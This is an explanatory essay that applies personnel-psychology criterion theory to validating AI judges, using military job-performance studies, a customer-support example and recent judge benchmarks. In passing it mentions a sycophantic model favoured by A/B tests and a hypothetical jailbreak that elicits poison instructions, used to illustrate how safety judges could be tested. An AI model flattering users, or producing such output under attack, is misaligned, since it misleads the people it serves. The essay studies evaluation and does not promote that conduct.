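Researchers can't always randomise individual cases. The Kenyan researchers assigned the tool to clinicians rather than patients, because clinicians who learn from its warnings will apply the lesson to later patients too. The earlier study provided evidence of such learning, as the share of visits that began with a serious warning fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who could see the warnings. But 103 clinicians, even with thousands of patients, provide less information than thousands of independently assigned patients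 would. Clinicians may also pass on what they have learned to colleagues in the same clinic, which makes the two groups more alike and the tool look less useful.

Random assignment removes distortions that come from who is in each group, but not those that the system itself produces. If an AI tool makes clinicians write longer notes, and reviewers give better marks to longer notes, the group with the tool will get better marks whether or not its patients get better care. Random assignment also doesn't add anything that the criterion omits. A pushy sales assistant will still beat a patient one in a randomised test if the company counts payments and ignores refunds. Even if OpenAI's A/B tests had been ten times as large, they could still have favoured the sycophantic model, because none of their measures counted flattery as a fault.

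## How does personnel psychology advise choosing a criterion?

Personnel psychologists have developed a procedure for choosing among measures of job performance, all of which are flawed. Most of it is in two American documents. SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) is the profession's own guidance and an official statement of the American Psychological Association. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, sets out how employers can show that a hiring test is related to the job.

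The Guidelines may soon lose their legal standing. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to rescind them, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The federal government's personnel office removed its own references to them on 31 July 2026, after the Justice Department concluded that the Guidelines conflict with civil rights law. The dispute is about when a test that screens out more of one group than another is unlawful, so it has little bearing on how to choose a sound criterion. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) notes that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed methods.

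### The procedure

1. Study the work before choosing a measure. The Guidelines, in the text printed by the EEOC (2000), ask for "a review of job information" to find relevant measures. They let an employer skip a full job analysis for a few measures, such as error rate and absenteeism, if the employer can show that the measure matters in that workplace. Gottfredson warns that job analysts sometimes discard rare tasks before asking how critical they are. Analysts can also miss what happens between tasks, such as setting priorities or coping with a colleague's mistake.

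2. Argue that the measure is relevant. Gottfredson divides this into two questions: what kind of performance the measure captures, and whether that kind of performance serves the organization's goal. Careful sampling of tasks helps to answer the first but not the second, because the analyst may have sampled from the wrong set of tasks.

3. List what each measure probably omits and what may distort it. California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) says that criteria should be reliable and free from contamination, and that employers should not choose them for convenience. The most important faults to look for are those related to the predictor, since they can make the worse of two judges look better.

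4. Keep the people who supply the criterion ignorant of the predictor's scores. The Guidelines tell employers to make sure that test scores do not influence any judgment of performance that will serve as a criterion.

5. Use several methods and several raters, so that the criterion does not depend on the faults of one form or one person.

6. Estimate the reliability of each measure, by measuring twice or by having a second rater mark the same work. Any correction for random error depends on this estimate. The National Research Council's *Evaluating the Quality of Performance Measures* (1991) advises researchers who correct a validity coefficient to report the uncorrected one as well.

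7. Check again when the work or the purpose changes. A new version of an AI system, for example, may fail in ways that the old criterion doesn't record.

Research on search engines offers an example of an irrelevant criterion. In early rounds of TREC's web contest, several teams tried using the links between pages to improve their results. They concluded that links didn't help and probably made results worse, although links are extremely helpful in web search. Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* that the contest's tasks and its standard of relevance did not represent how people used the web. Scoring the same tasks more carefully would not have helped. The psychologist Wherry criticized this kind of diligence in 1957, writing that his colleagues did not know what they were doing but were "doing it very carefully".

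In *E Pluribus Unum?*, Cucina and Hayes (2024) argue for using several methods and several raters. They reply to Foster and colleagues that supervisors' ratings neither are nor should be the primary criterion for hiring tests. The American military validates its tests against training results, and other researchers have used job knowledge tests, work samples and simulations. Supervisors' ratings are cheap, but their quality can be poor. When supervisors at the Drug Enforcement Administration rated candidates for promotion, the average was almost a perfect 5, and ratings that vary so little can hardly show whether a test works.

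Foster and colleagues suggested finding out which aspects of performance each supervisor values and matching applicants to supervisors accordingly. Cucina and Hayes object that most employees work for several supervisors over the years, and sometimes in the same week, so the company should want a test that predicts whether supervisors in general will consider an applicant good. Their argument is convincing for most jobs, but less so for an AI system that writes for one person at a time.

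Cucina and Hayes also warn against choosing a criterion because it gives a higher validity coefficient. They compare this to the folly Steven Kerr described in 1975 of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Researchers would praise themselves for better coefficients while job performance stayed the same. A developer does much the same by comparing an AI judge's scores with votes, clicks, sales and expert marks, then reporting only the closest match.

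### Gottfredson's five grounds

A developer who follows this procedure usually ends up with several candidate measures. Gottfredson proposes comparing them on five grounds: validity, reliability, susceptibility to compromise, cost and acceptability.

Validity comes first, because a measure that doesn't capture performance relevant to the purpose is no use, however cheap or popular it is. Validity also depends on details that people often settle without much thought, such as whether a company cares about what its employees can do at their best or what they do on an ordinary day, and whether it cares about their average work or how much of it falls below an acceptable standard. Two AI systems with the same average score can differ greatly in how often they give a disastrous answer, and for medical advice that rate may matter far more than the average.

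How reliable a criterion must be depends on its use. Random error in ratings needn't stop a company from choosing the right test, but if the company also uses the ratings to decide pay rises, it will reward some people for luck.

Susceptibility to compromise is how easily extended use damages a measure. The people who give a test can compromise it. Gottfredson cites a finding that military examiners often coached soldiers during hands-on tests, as if they were still training them. Test content can also leak. A written test can be given to a large group at once, but a hands-on test may take weeks to give to everyone, and those who have finished will talk to those who haven't. Higher stakes can distort ratings too, since a supervisor who rates frankly for a research study may become generous once the ratings affect pay. AI developers face similar risks when private test problems leak into training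 data or when annotators tire and start to skim.

The cost of a measure includes both developing and using it. Hands-on tests need equipment, examiners and hours away from work. Ratings are inexpensive unless supervisors have to keep notes all year. Acceptability means that workers, unions, managers and regulators consider the measure fair. They tend to prefer measures that resemble the job and don't depend on anyone's opinion. A measure that looks less plausible may be just as valid, but Gottfredson advises taking perceptions seriously even when they are wrong, because they can greatly affect how the organization functions.

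She gives no formula for weighing these grounds against one another, because whether greater validity is worth the extra money depends on what the organization values.

### The Job Performance Measurement project

The American military carried out the largest test of this approach in the 1980s. All the services used the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of ten written tests, to choose recruits and assign them to jobs. The services had traditionally validated it against training performance, because those records were available, credible and reasonably reliable. But training grades came mostly from written tests, so they probably gave too much credit for verbal ability and too little for handling equipment.

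This worry was practical as well as scientific, because the number of young people of recruiting age was about to shrink and military jobs were becoming more complex. If the battery favoured people who were good at classroom work, the services might be turning away others who would have done the job well.

The Job Performance Measurement project, which included the Army's Project A, therefore set out to measure performance on the job. The services built hands-on tests and used them as the benchmark for judging cheaper measures. A Marine rifleman, for example, had to find his way across country, give first aid, operate a radio and fire a rifle with live ammunition. Twelve basic duties counted for 60 percent of his score, live rifle fire for 25 percent, and more advanced versions of two of the duties for 15 percent.

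The choice of weights affected how valid the aptitude battery looked. Riflemen's scores on its general technical section correlated at 0.51 with land navigation, but at only 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with throwing hand grenades. The battery would have looked more valid if navigation had counted for more and shooting for less. Job experts rightly set the weights by how important they thought each task was, but the hands-on score still depended on their opinion. Parts of the score were also unreliable. When riflemen repeated a test with the squad automatic weapon, their two scores correlated at 0.20.

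The services then compared cheaper measures with the hands-on scores.

| Cheaper measure | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|
| Interview in which the person explains how to do a task (three Air Force jobs) | 0.54 to 0.81 |
| Written test of job knowledge (Army, Marine Corps and Navy jobs) | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Written test on the content of training (nine Army jobs) | 0.14 to 0.58 |
| Ratings of performance in the specific job (nine Army jobs) | 0.18 to 0.28 |

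Interviews did best in air traffic control, perhaps because much of that job is talking. They also let the Air Force cover tasks that were too dangerous, slow or expensive to test directly. Ratings did worst in the Army. In the Navy and Air Force, supervisor, peer and self-ratings correlated with the hands-on scores at 0.09 to 0.45.

The job knowledge test is cheap and agrees fairly well with the benchmark. Its weakness is that it is a written test, like the aptitude battery that serves as the predictor, so someone who reads quickly and is good at multiple-choice questions will do well on both. In all 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs where researchers could make the comparison, the battery correlated more highly with the knowledge test than with the hands-on test.

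The choice of criterion also affected which abilities seemed to matter. Among riflemen, verbal, quantitative and technical ability predicted the knowledge test about equally well, with verbal very slightly ahead, but technical ability best predicted the hands-on score. The National Research Council therefore suggested a stricter standard than correlation, under which a cheaper measure is an adequate substitute if it leads to the same decisions about which predictors to use. A developer who validates one language model's scores against another's should worry about the same problem, because both models may give higher scores to the same kind of prose.

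The aptitude battery predicted performance on the job, which was a harder test than predicting success in the classroom. A general score from the battery correlated positively with hands-on performance in all 23 jobs, with a median of 0.26, or 0.38 after correction for range restriction. On average, people with the lowest aptitude scores performed slightly worse after more than three years in the job than those with the highest scores did in their first year. The psychologists who worked with wartime pilots had never managed to show a similar link to performance in combat.

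The hands-on tests still missed much of a soldier's performance. When the Army analysed about 270 measurements of each soldier, it found five broad aspects of performance. Two were technical skill in the soldier's own job and general soldiering skill, which the Army measured using the hands-on and written tests. The other three were effort and leadership, personal discipline, and fitness and military bearing, which it had to assess mainly from ratings and records. This probably helps explain why ratings agreed so little with the hands-on scores.

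The tests also could not reproduce combat, where soldiers fear for their lives and have to improvise when radios fail and spare parts don't arrive. Cucina and Hayes quote a description of hands-on tests as the "gold standard" for job performance. That is fair if it means the best available measure of technical skill, but an army that used only these tests might choose skilled soldiers who ignored orders.

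### One criterion or several?

With five aspects of performance, the Army could validate a test against each one or combine them into one score. Psychologists had argued about this choice for decades. In "The Dollar Criterion" (1950), Brogden and Taylor proposed putting a monetary value on everything a worker does. For a machine operator, a company could add up the value of the parts produced and subtract the cost of spoiled material, damaged equipment and other people's time. The result is one figure with a clear meaning, and a company needs some way to reach an overall judgment because it must either hire an applicant or not.

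Robert Guion in 1961 and Marvin Dunnette in 1963 argued for keeping the criteria separate. If two aspects of performance are unrelated, their sum is hard to interpret, because people can reach the same total in opposite ways. Suppose a company checks two AI judges against two uncorrelated criteria: whether an answer solves the customer's problem and whether it is courteous. Judge P's scores correlate at 0.50 with solving the problem and 0.10 with courtesy, and judge Q's do the reverse. Both judges then correlate at (0.50 + 0.10)/√2, or 0.42, with an equally weighted composite of the two criteria. The company couldn't tell from that figure that P mainly tracks whether answers solve the problem and Q mainly tracks courtesy.

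The Army's results support this argument. Tests of mental ability best predicted the two kinds of technical skill, while measures of temperament and interests made predictions of effort, discipline and fitness much more accurate, and sometimes predicted them best. Analyzing only a single overall score would have hidden this difference.

Frank Schmidt and Leon Kaplan concluded in 1971 that the choice between a composite and separate criteria depends on the purpose. A company making a decision needs a composite that reflects the overall value of the work, while a researcher trying to understand why a test works needs separate criteria. They suggested that most people validating tests should use both, and this seems right for AI judges too. If solving the problem counts twice as much as courtesy, judge P's coefficient against the composite rises to 0.49 and judge Q's falls to 0.31. Readers can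 see why from the separate figures, and can recalculate if they disagree with the weights.

The weights depend on the decision. Brown's textbook chapter *The Criterion Domain* weights six aspects of performance one way for choosing whom to promote and another way for choosing whom to dismiss. Putting a price on each aspect would settle the weights, but a price for courtesy or a soldier's discipline would be largely a guess. Gottfredson considers a common scale in dollars unlikely and probably unnecessary, as long as people can rate how important each difference is.

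Combining criteria doesn't always improve prediction either. Hodge (2010), in *Issues In Validity Generalization The Criterion Problem*, studied 378 employees of an international financial institution. Hodge combined ratings of their current performance and potential, expecting this to reduce the effects of contamination and deficiency, but relationships with single criteria were at least as strong as those with the combination. However, a criterion is not better just because a test predicts it more easily. The combined rating might still have been closer to what the institution wanted, which can't be determined from the correlations.

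### An example: judging customer-support answers

Suppose a broadband company uses an AI system to draft replies to customers, and an AI judge scores each draft from 1 to 10. The company plans to send drafts that score 7 or more straight to the customer and have a human agent handle the rest. The company therefore mainly needs to know how many bad drafts the judge will let through and how many good ones it will hold back.

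The company begins by reading several hundred past requests and talking to agents, technicians and customers. Most requests are about slow connections and confusing bills. A few are rare but critical, such as one from a customer whose medical alarm depends on the line, or one from somebody trying to find out a former partner's new address. The company then writes down its ultimate criterion:

*A good answer solves the customer's actual problem, or passes it to someone who can, with no needless effort. The customer understands what to do and what it will cost. The answer promises only what the company will deliver, discloses nobody else's information and puts nobody in danger.*

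Four measures are readily available.

| Measure | What it omits | What can distort it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's star rating after the reply | Mistakes the customer hasn't noticed; the views of customers who don't rate | Anger about the price or the fault; a charming tone | Ask a random sample again after two weeks; compare answers to similar requests |
| No further contact within two weeks | Customers who gave up or changed supplier | Faults that clear up unaided; new, unrelated faults | Phone some of the silent customers; record the reason for each new contact |
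| Marks from the company's quality team | Whether the advice worked in the customer's home | Length and polish; knowledge of the judge's score | Hide the score; use two reviewers; give them the account records |
| Line and billing records | Courtesy, clarity, and problems that leave no record | Repairs or refunds made by other staff | Check who made each change; randomly assign similar requests to different systems |

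These measures can agree with one another and still be wrong. A customer who accepts a false explanation of an overcharge may give five stars and never write again. The conversation would look successful by both its rating and the lack of further contact, and a judge that gives confident explanations higher scores would also rate it a success.

The company therefore pays for a better measure on a sample of requests, as the military did with its hands-on tests. It picks 1,000 requests at random and sends the drafted replies regardless of their scores. A safety reviewer blocks any reply that could endanger someone or disclose private information, and blocked replies count as bad. Two experienced agents, who don't know the judge's scores, then investigate each case. They read the account records, follow the instructions on the same equipment the customer has, and phone the customer after two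 weeks. A third agent settles disagreements. If each agent spends an hour on each case, the study takes at least 2,000 hours, or about a year of one employee's work, which is far too slow for everyday use but affordable for one important decision.

Before looking at the agents' verdicts, the company writes down which results would make it reject the judge. The judge has passed 700 of the 1,000 drafts. The company can tolerate a long-run rate of 5 percent bad answers among the drafts the judge passes, or 35 out of 700. A judge with a worse rate could pass 35 or fewer bad answers by luck, so the company sets the limit at 23, the highest number for which the 95 percent confidence interval stays below 5 percent. The company will also reject the judge for holding back more than a quarter of the good drafts or for passing any draft that the safety reviewer stopped. If the two agents often disagree,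 the company will reconsider its instructions to them before drawing any conclusion about the judge.

Suppose the agents find 200 bad drafts, none of them dangerous. The judge held back 160 of these and passed 40, and it also held back 140 of the 800 good drafts. The correlation between the judge's decisions and the agents' verdicts is 0.55, which would be outstanding for a hiring test. Without the rule, the company might well have adopted the judge because of that correlation. But the judge fails because it passed 40 bad drafts, well over the limit of 23.

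A table showing how many drafts at each score were bad would now be more useful than the correlation. The National Research Council recommends such tables for hiring tests. In its invented example of 400 people, the correlation is 0.40, and 47 percent of those with low test scores perform unacceptably, compared with 2 percent of those with high scores. The broadband company might find that most of the bad drafts it passed had scored 7, and raise the pass mark to 8. It should then test the new mark on a fresh sample, because a mark chosen to suit these 1,000 drafts will probably look better on them than on others.

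The same sample shows which of the four cheap measures the company can rely on from month to month. To meet the Council's stricter standard, the company should have several judges score the drafts and check whether a cheap measure would pick the same judge as the agents' verdicts. A measure that picks a different judge is unsuitable for choosing one, even if it correlates well with the verdicts. The company should repeat the expensive study, perhaps with a smaller sample, when it changes its prices, its equipment or the system that writes the drafts.

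### Current proposals for AI judges

AI researchers have begun to propose similar procedures. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers five cards with 45 questions for people who use language models as judges. The cards cover the context, the evaluation criteria, prototype testing, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Many of the questions would be familiar to a personnel psychologist, such as who the evaluation is for, what the criteria miss, whether anyone has tested the judge's validity and reliability, and what harm wrong results could cause.

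However, "criteria" in the cards means the qualities the judge should assess, such as the fluency of a summary. The question about what the criteria miss is therefore about the judge's task, not the votes or sales that a developer checks the judge against. A later question covers how the developer evaluates the judge, and its guidance mentions correlation with human judgment as a popular method. A careful developer could discuss the faults of those human judgments under the questions on validity and limitations. But no question covers what the downstream measure omits, what distorts it, or whether the annotators had seen the judge's verdicts, so the broadband company could answer all 45 questions and still rely on star ratings.

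The cards are also less strict about failure. They call for developers to report when they stopped refining the judge, but suggest that moderate agreement may be acceptable if it matches the state of the art or suits the intended use. Suitability for the use is a sensible standard, but matching the state of the art isn't enough, because even the best judge available may pass too many bad answers. Including difficult cases in the test set, as the cards advise, helps find weaknesses, but developers should report those cases separately from the random sample, since mixing the two gives misleading error rates.

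In other respects, the cards go further than the hiring tradition needed to. They include the exact version of the model, its instructions, its settings and the other versions that the developer tried. Unlike a printed hiring test, a judge model can change without notice when its supplier updates it. The paper reports no trial of whether teams that use the cards end up with better judges.

Thomas and colleagues distinguish a system's apparent effectiveness, its score in an evaluation, from its actual effectiveness for the people who use it. They think researchers have worked too much on raising scores and too little on checking whether the scores mean anything. Since a disagreement between an AI judge and human assessors doesn't show which is wrong, Thomas and colleagues recommend comparing both with a small set of "gold" assessments by people who know the subject and had the need that prompted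 the request.

This resembles the military's use of hands-on tests and is expensive for the same reason. One TREC contest employs six assessors for two to four weeks and typically gets judgments on only a few tens of queries. People who meet both conditions can also be hard to find. Most people who ask about a rash are not dermatologists, and the broadband company's customers have the problem but not the expertise. The company combined agents' investigations with phone calls to customers because neither group could supply the whole criterion.

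## What evidence is left when no adequate outcome can be observed?

The broadband company could check its judge because bad answers were common and agents could investigate each case in about an hour. Serious harms are usually much rarer. Suppose one in 10,000 of a health assistant's conversations is seriously harmful, and a developer wants to validate a judge that flags them. A random sample would need about 500,000 conversations to include 50 harmful ones. At a minute per conversation, reading the sample would take one employee about four years.

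Suppose the judge has the same error rates as the monitor of an agent's million actions, so it catches 90 percent of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones. If 50 of about 500,000 conversations are harmful, only 45 of its roughly 5,000 alarms, or about 0.9 percent, are correct. In a test set where half the conversations were harmful, 99 percent of the same judge's alarms would be correct.

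The share of harmful conversations that the judge catches is harder to measure. Checking every alarm takes about 84 hours and finds the 45 harmful conversations the judge caught, but the five it missed are among the 495,000 it didn't flag. Suppose the developer reads 10,000 of those at random and finds nothing harmful. The developer can then be 95 percent confident that the rate of missed harm is below about 3 in 10,000, which still allows for almost 150 missed cases. So the developer can't tell from this sample whether the judge caught 45 of 50 harmful conversations or 45 of nearly 200.

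Developers can get more cases by writing harmful conversations themselves, but these cover only harms they have thought of. If the outcome is delayed, a larger sample doesn't help. Someone who follows an investment recommendation may not know for years whether it was sound, and a good return may just be luck.

### The criterion as a measure

In 1973 the psychologist Lawrence James argued that a criterion is itself a measure, so researchers have to show what it measures. Psychologists call this construct validation, where a construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as diligence or harmfulness. Gottfredson describes validation as testing hypotheses. If sales volume reflects selling skill, for example, it should rise after good training and stay much the same when a salesperson changes territory. A Virginia Tech thesis, *An empirical examination of alternative measures of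 job performance* (1987), developed James's suggestions into hypotheses about how performance measures should relate to one another and to hiring tests.

John Binning and Gerald Barrett used the same idea in 1989 to set out the inferences that connect a test with the performance an employer wants. Their scheme has four elements: the test score, the construct it should reflect, the criterion measure, and the performance domain, meaning the behaviour and results the organization values. If the health assistant's developer used a judge that scores whether an answer claims more than the evidence supports, the links would be as follows.

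| Link | What it means here | Can the developer test it without the final outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Score to construct | The judge's score reflects overstatement | Yes, with texts whose faults are known |
| Construct to performance domain | Overstated answers lead people to harm | Partly, with experiments on what people decide after reading them |
| Criterion measure to performance domain | Recorded injuries reflect the harm that matters | Partly, by studying what the records omit |
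| Score to criterion measure | The judge's score predicts recorded injuries | No |
| Score to performance domain | The judge's score predicts the harm that matters | No, only indirectly |

The developer cares most about the final link, between the score and real harm, and can support it indirectly in two ways. One is to show that the score predicts recorded injuries and that recorded injuries reflect real harm. The other is to show that the score reflects the construct, overstatement, and that overstatement leads to harm. The second way can still be used when there are too few recorded injuries to analyse.

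A judge's score may not reflect the construct even when its instructions describe the right faults. Psychologists disagree about how much a match in content proves. Kevin Murphy's 2009 article "Content validation is useful for many things, but validity isn't one of them" drew a response from Binning and LeBreton (2009), *Coherent Conceptualization Is Useful for Many Things*. Research cited by Chehbouni and colleagues gives a particular reason for doubt about AI judges. In it, language models often used their own interpretation of a quality instead of the one in their instructions, and confused separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

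### Changing the text to see whether the verdict changes

A developer can test whether a judge responds to a quality by changing only that quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with scientific claims in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. One example is the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin". Changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim broader, and changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" makes it stronger. Either edit should change a judge's verdict on whether the claim goes beyond its evidence, but rearranging the clauses or changing the formatting should not.

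Three people compared each pair of sentences without knowing which had been edited, and decided whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. The majority decision matched the intended effect for 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim, and the other 42 were dropped. Using people for this step matters because the judges might have shared a language model's mistakes about which edits were real changes.

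Seven AI judges then graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts with a threshold, set separately for each judge so that at least 90 percent of the irrelevant edits left the verdict unchanged. On average, the judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5 percent of the irrelevant edits but changed after only 31.9 percent of the relevant ones.

| Judge | Stability | Response to real change |
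|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |

Llama 4 Scout, one of the two most stable judges, was the least responsive. A judge that gave every text the same verdict would be perfectly stable but useless. Real changes altered the judges' verdicts nearly six times as often as irrelevant ones, so the judges did detect some of them. They detected broader claims (0.383) more often than stronger ones (0.262), and the removal of a hedge such as "may" least often (0.210). In a health assistant, such an edit could turn "this may help" into "this helps".

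The results probably understate what the best current judges can do, because all seven were small or inexpensive models. A coarse grading scale can also hide a change that a judge has detected. The stability figure may overstate the judges' stability, since it doesn't cover padding. Chen and colleagues had planned to include longer versions of the same claim, but their annotators disagreed too often about whether the extra words changed its meaning. They also say in their abstract that telling a model to be accurate affects breadth and strength in opposite ways, but they acknowledge that they have not measured this.

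The same paper offers a way to check the labels developers use to validate judges. A simple program that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting matched 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers. Guessing would match 50 percent. On three other public sets, the program matched between 55 and 62 percent. A judge that agrees with 67 percent of the MT-Bench votes may therefore rely only on surface features too. As with Arena's votes, though, a link between votes and length doesn't show that the votes are wrong.

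### Consistency within a set of scores

Some statistics need neither outcomes nor correct labels, which makes them attractive when both are scarce. One is KR-20, a coefficient that psychologists use to check whether the yes-or-no items in a test measure something in common. For a checklist of K points, it is

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

Here p_j is the share of answers credited with point j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 is high when answers that contain one point tend to contain the others. If the points appeared in answers independently of one another, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the variances of the individual points, and KR-20 would be about zero even with perfect marking.

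Zhu calculated KR-20 for Claude Haiku 4.5's marks on the short science answers, whose correct marks were already known. The judge's marks gave 0.5223 and the correct marks gave 0.5231, so the figure of about 0.52 reflects the test material rather than the judge's reliability.

The close match was partly a coincidence. Independent errors at the judge's rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors tended to cluster in the same answers, which raised it again. Zhu's simulations are better evidence of the general problem. With the error rate fixed at the judge's 4.72 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality, an effect of range restriction. In another comparison, judges with error rates of 10 and 20 percent got almost the same coefficient, because the judge with the higher error rate marked a more varied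 set of answers.

Zhu recommends reporting any such coefficient beside the value it would have if the marks contained no errors. A developer without correct labels can still learn something about the judge by rewording its instructions and seeing whether its verdicts change. Repeating the same question in the same words is a weaker test, because it shows only random variation in the judge's answers.

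### Judging investments before the returns are known

In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) of the company Blossom AI combined several of these checks in a setting where outcomes arrive too late. Four AI models made 1,000 trading decisions from short records of cryptocurrency prices and explained each one. Three AI judges then scored the explanations from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as how well they dealt with risk. Before collecting any scores, the researchers decided how closely the judges had to agree for a result to support a published claim.

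Agreement was measured with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and treats a near miss as partial agreement. Overall agreement was 0.7168, well above the required 0.4, but this figure concealed much lower agreement on awareness of constraints, such as limits on cash and borrowing, where kappa was only 0.2022.

Vague scoring instructions may have been part of the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.6 initially scored highest on respecting constraints, but the Qwen model came first when the instructions required explicit arithmetic for the top mark. Only one judge did the rescoring, and it rescored only 120 explanations. A program could check some of this arithmetic without waiting for any returns, and Chang and colleagues propose such a check for future work.

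The researchers also planted 100 explanations to test the judges. Fifty were long, confident and wrong. These averaged 1.44, so the judges were not just rewarding length or confidence. The other fifty were correct but very short, and averaged 1.54, which was 2.81 points below the ordinary explanations. The judges agreed with one another, but they gave the correct and incorrect planted explanations almost the same score.

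Chang and colleagues suggest that scores drop sharply below about 60 words, but their own data make this doubtful. Eighty-four percent of Gemini's ordinary explanations were shorter than that, yet its average score was within 0.02 points of the averages for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, whose explanations were nearly always longer. The planted explanations probably differed in some other way, perhaps by leaving out points that the scoring instructions asked for. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate a preference for style from a preference for complete coverage.

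The paper doesn't claim to have measured investment skill, and it still treats actual returns as the final test. The method is useful because it shows which claims the scores can't support. For example, the judges consistently ranked Claude first but couldn't reliably order the other three models.

Judges of dangerous output need similar scrutiny. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) concludes that AI judges do not reliably measure how well models resist attacks. A developer could adapt the editing test to check these judges. Suppose an attack gets a model to write instructions for making a poison. Replacing the essential step with a useless one should change the judge's verdict on how dangerous the answer is, while changing the headings should not. Experts would have to confirm that the first edit removes the danger.

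### Can such evidence drift away from what matters?

A judge can pass all these tests and still not help prevent harm. For example, it might detect overstatement very well when most harm comes from warnings the assistant omits. Developers might then spend years improving a measure that misses the main cause of harm.

A judge's score can fail to predict harm even when both links in the argument are fairly strong. Suppose the score correlates at 0.8 with overstatement, and overstatement correlates at 0.5 with harm. The correlation between the score and harm could then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, by the formula for the limits on a judge's true validity.

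But the same calculation applies to a weak outcome measure. If the score correlates at 0.8 with users' complaints, and complaints correlate at 0.5 with harm, the range is the same. Complaints may also be biased in a predictable direction. A person who is told that a dangerous lump is harmless may be grateful and never complain, so a judge that flags the conversation will look wrong.

A weak outcome measure is no safer just because it records something that happened, but tests of the judge aren't sufficient either. Someone still has to show that the quality the judge detects affects the harm, perhaps by giving people accurate and overstated versions of the same advice and comparing their decisions. Such an experiment is much quicker than waiting for injuries, but people may act differently when their own health is at stake.

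### What each kind of evidence can rule out

These tests are better at exposing a bad judge than at proving that a judge is good.

| Evidence | What a bad result rules out | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant edits | That the verdict depends only on the intended quality | Whether the judge notices that quality at all |
| Edits to the quality itself | That the judge reliably notices changes of that kind | Whether the quality affects the outcome |
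| A surface-only program tried on the same labels | That matching the labels requires understanding the answers | Whether the labels are correct |
| Agreement between judges | That the judges' scores are interchangeable | Whether they share a fault |
| Planted cases | That the judge handles those cases correctly | How it handles cases nobody thought to plant |

KR-20 alone can't rule out either a good judge or a bad one, because the test material can make it high or low.

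Even a few real outcomes can add evidence that these tests lack. Suppose the developer of the health assistant knows of five conversations that led to serious injury. If the judge catches 90 percent of such cases, it has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of missing four or more of the five, so missing that many would be strong evidence against the claimed rate. Catching all five would be much weaker evidence for it, since a judge that catches only 55 percent of cases would do so about one time in twenty. The five cases should come from before the judge was in use. If it has already been blocking harmful conversations, the ones that still led to injury will mostly be those it missed, so even a very good judge will score badly on them.
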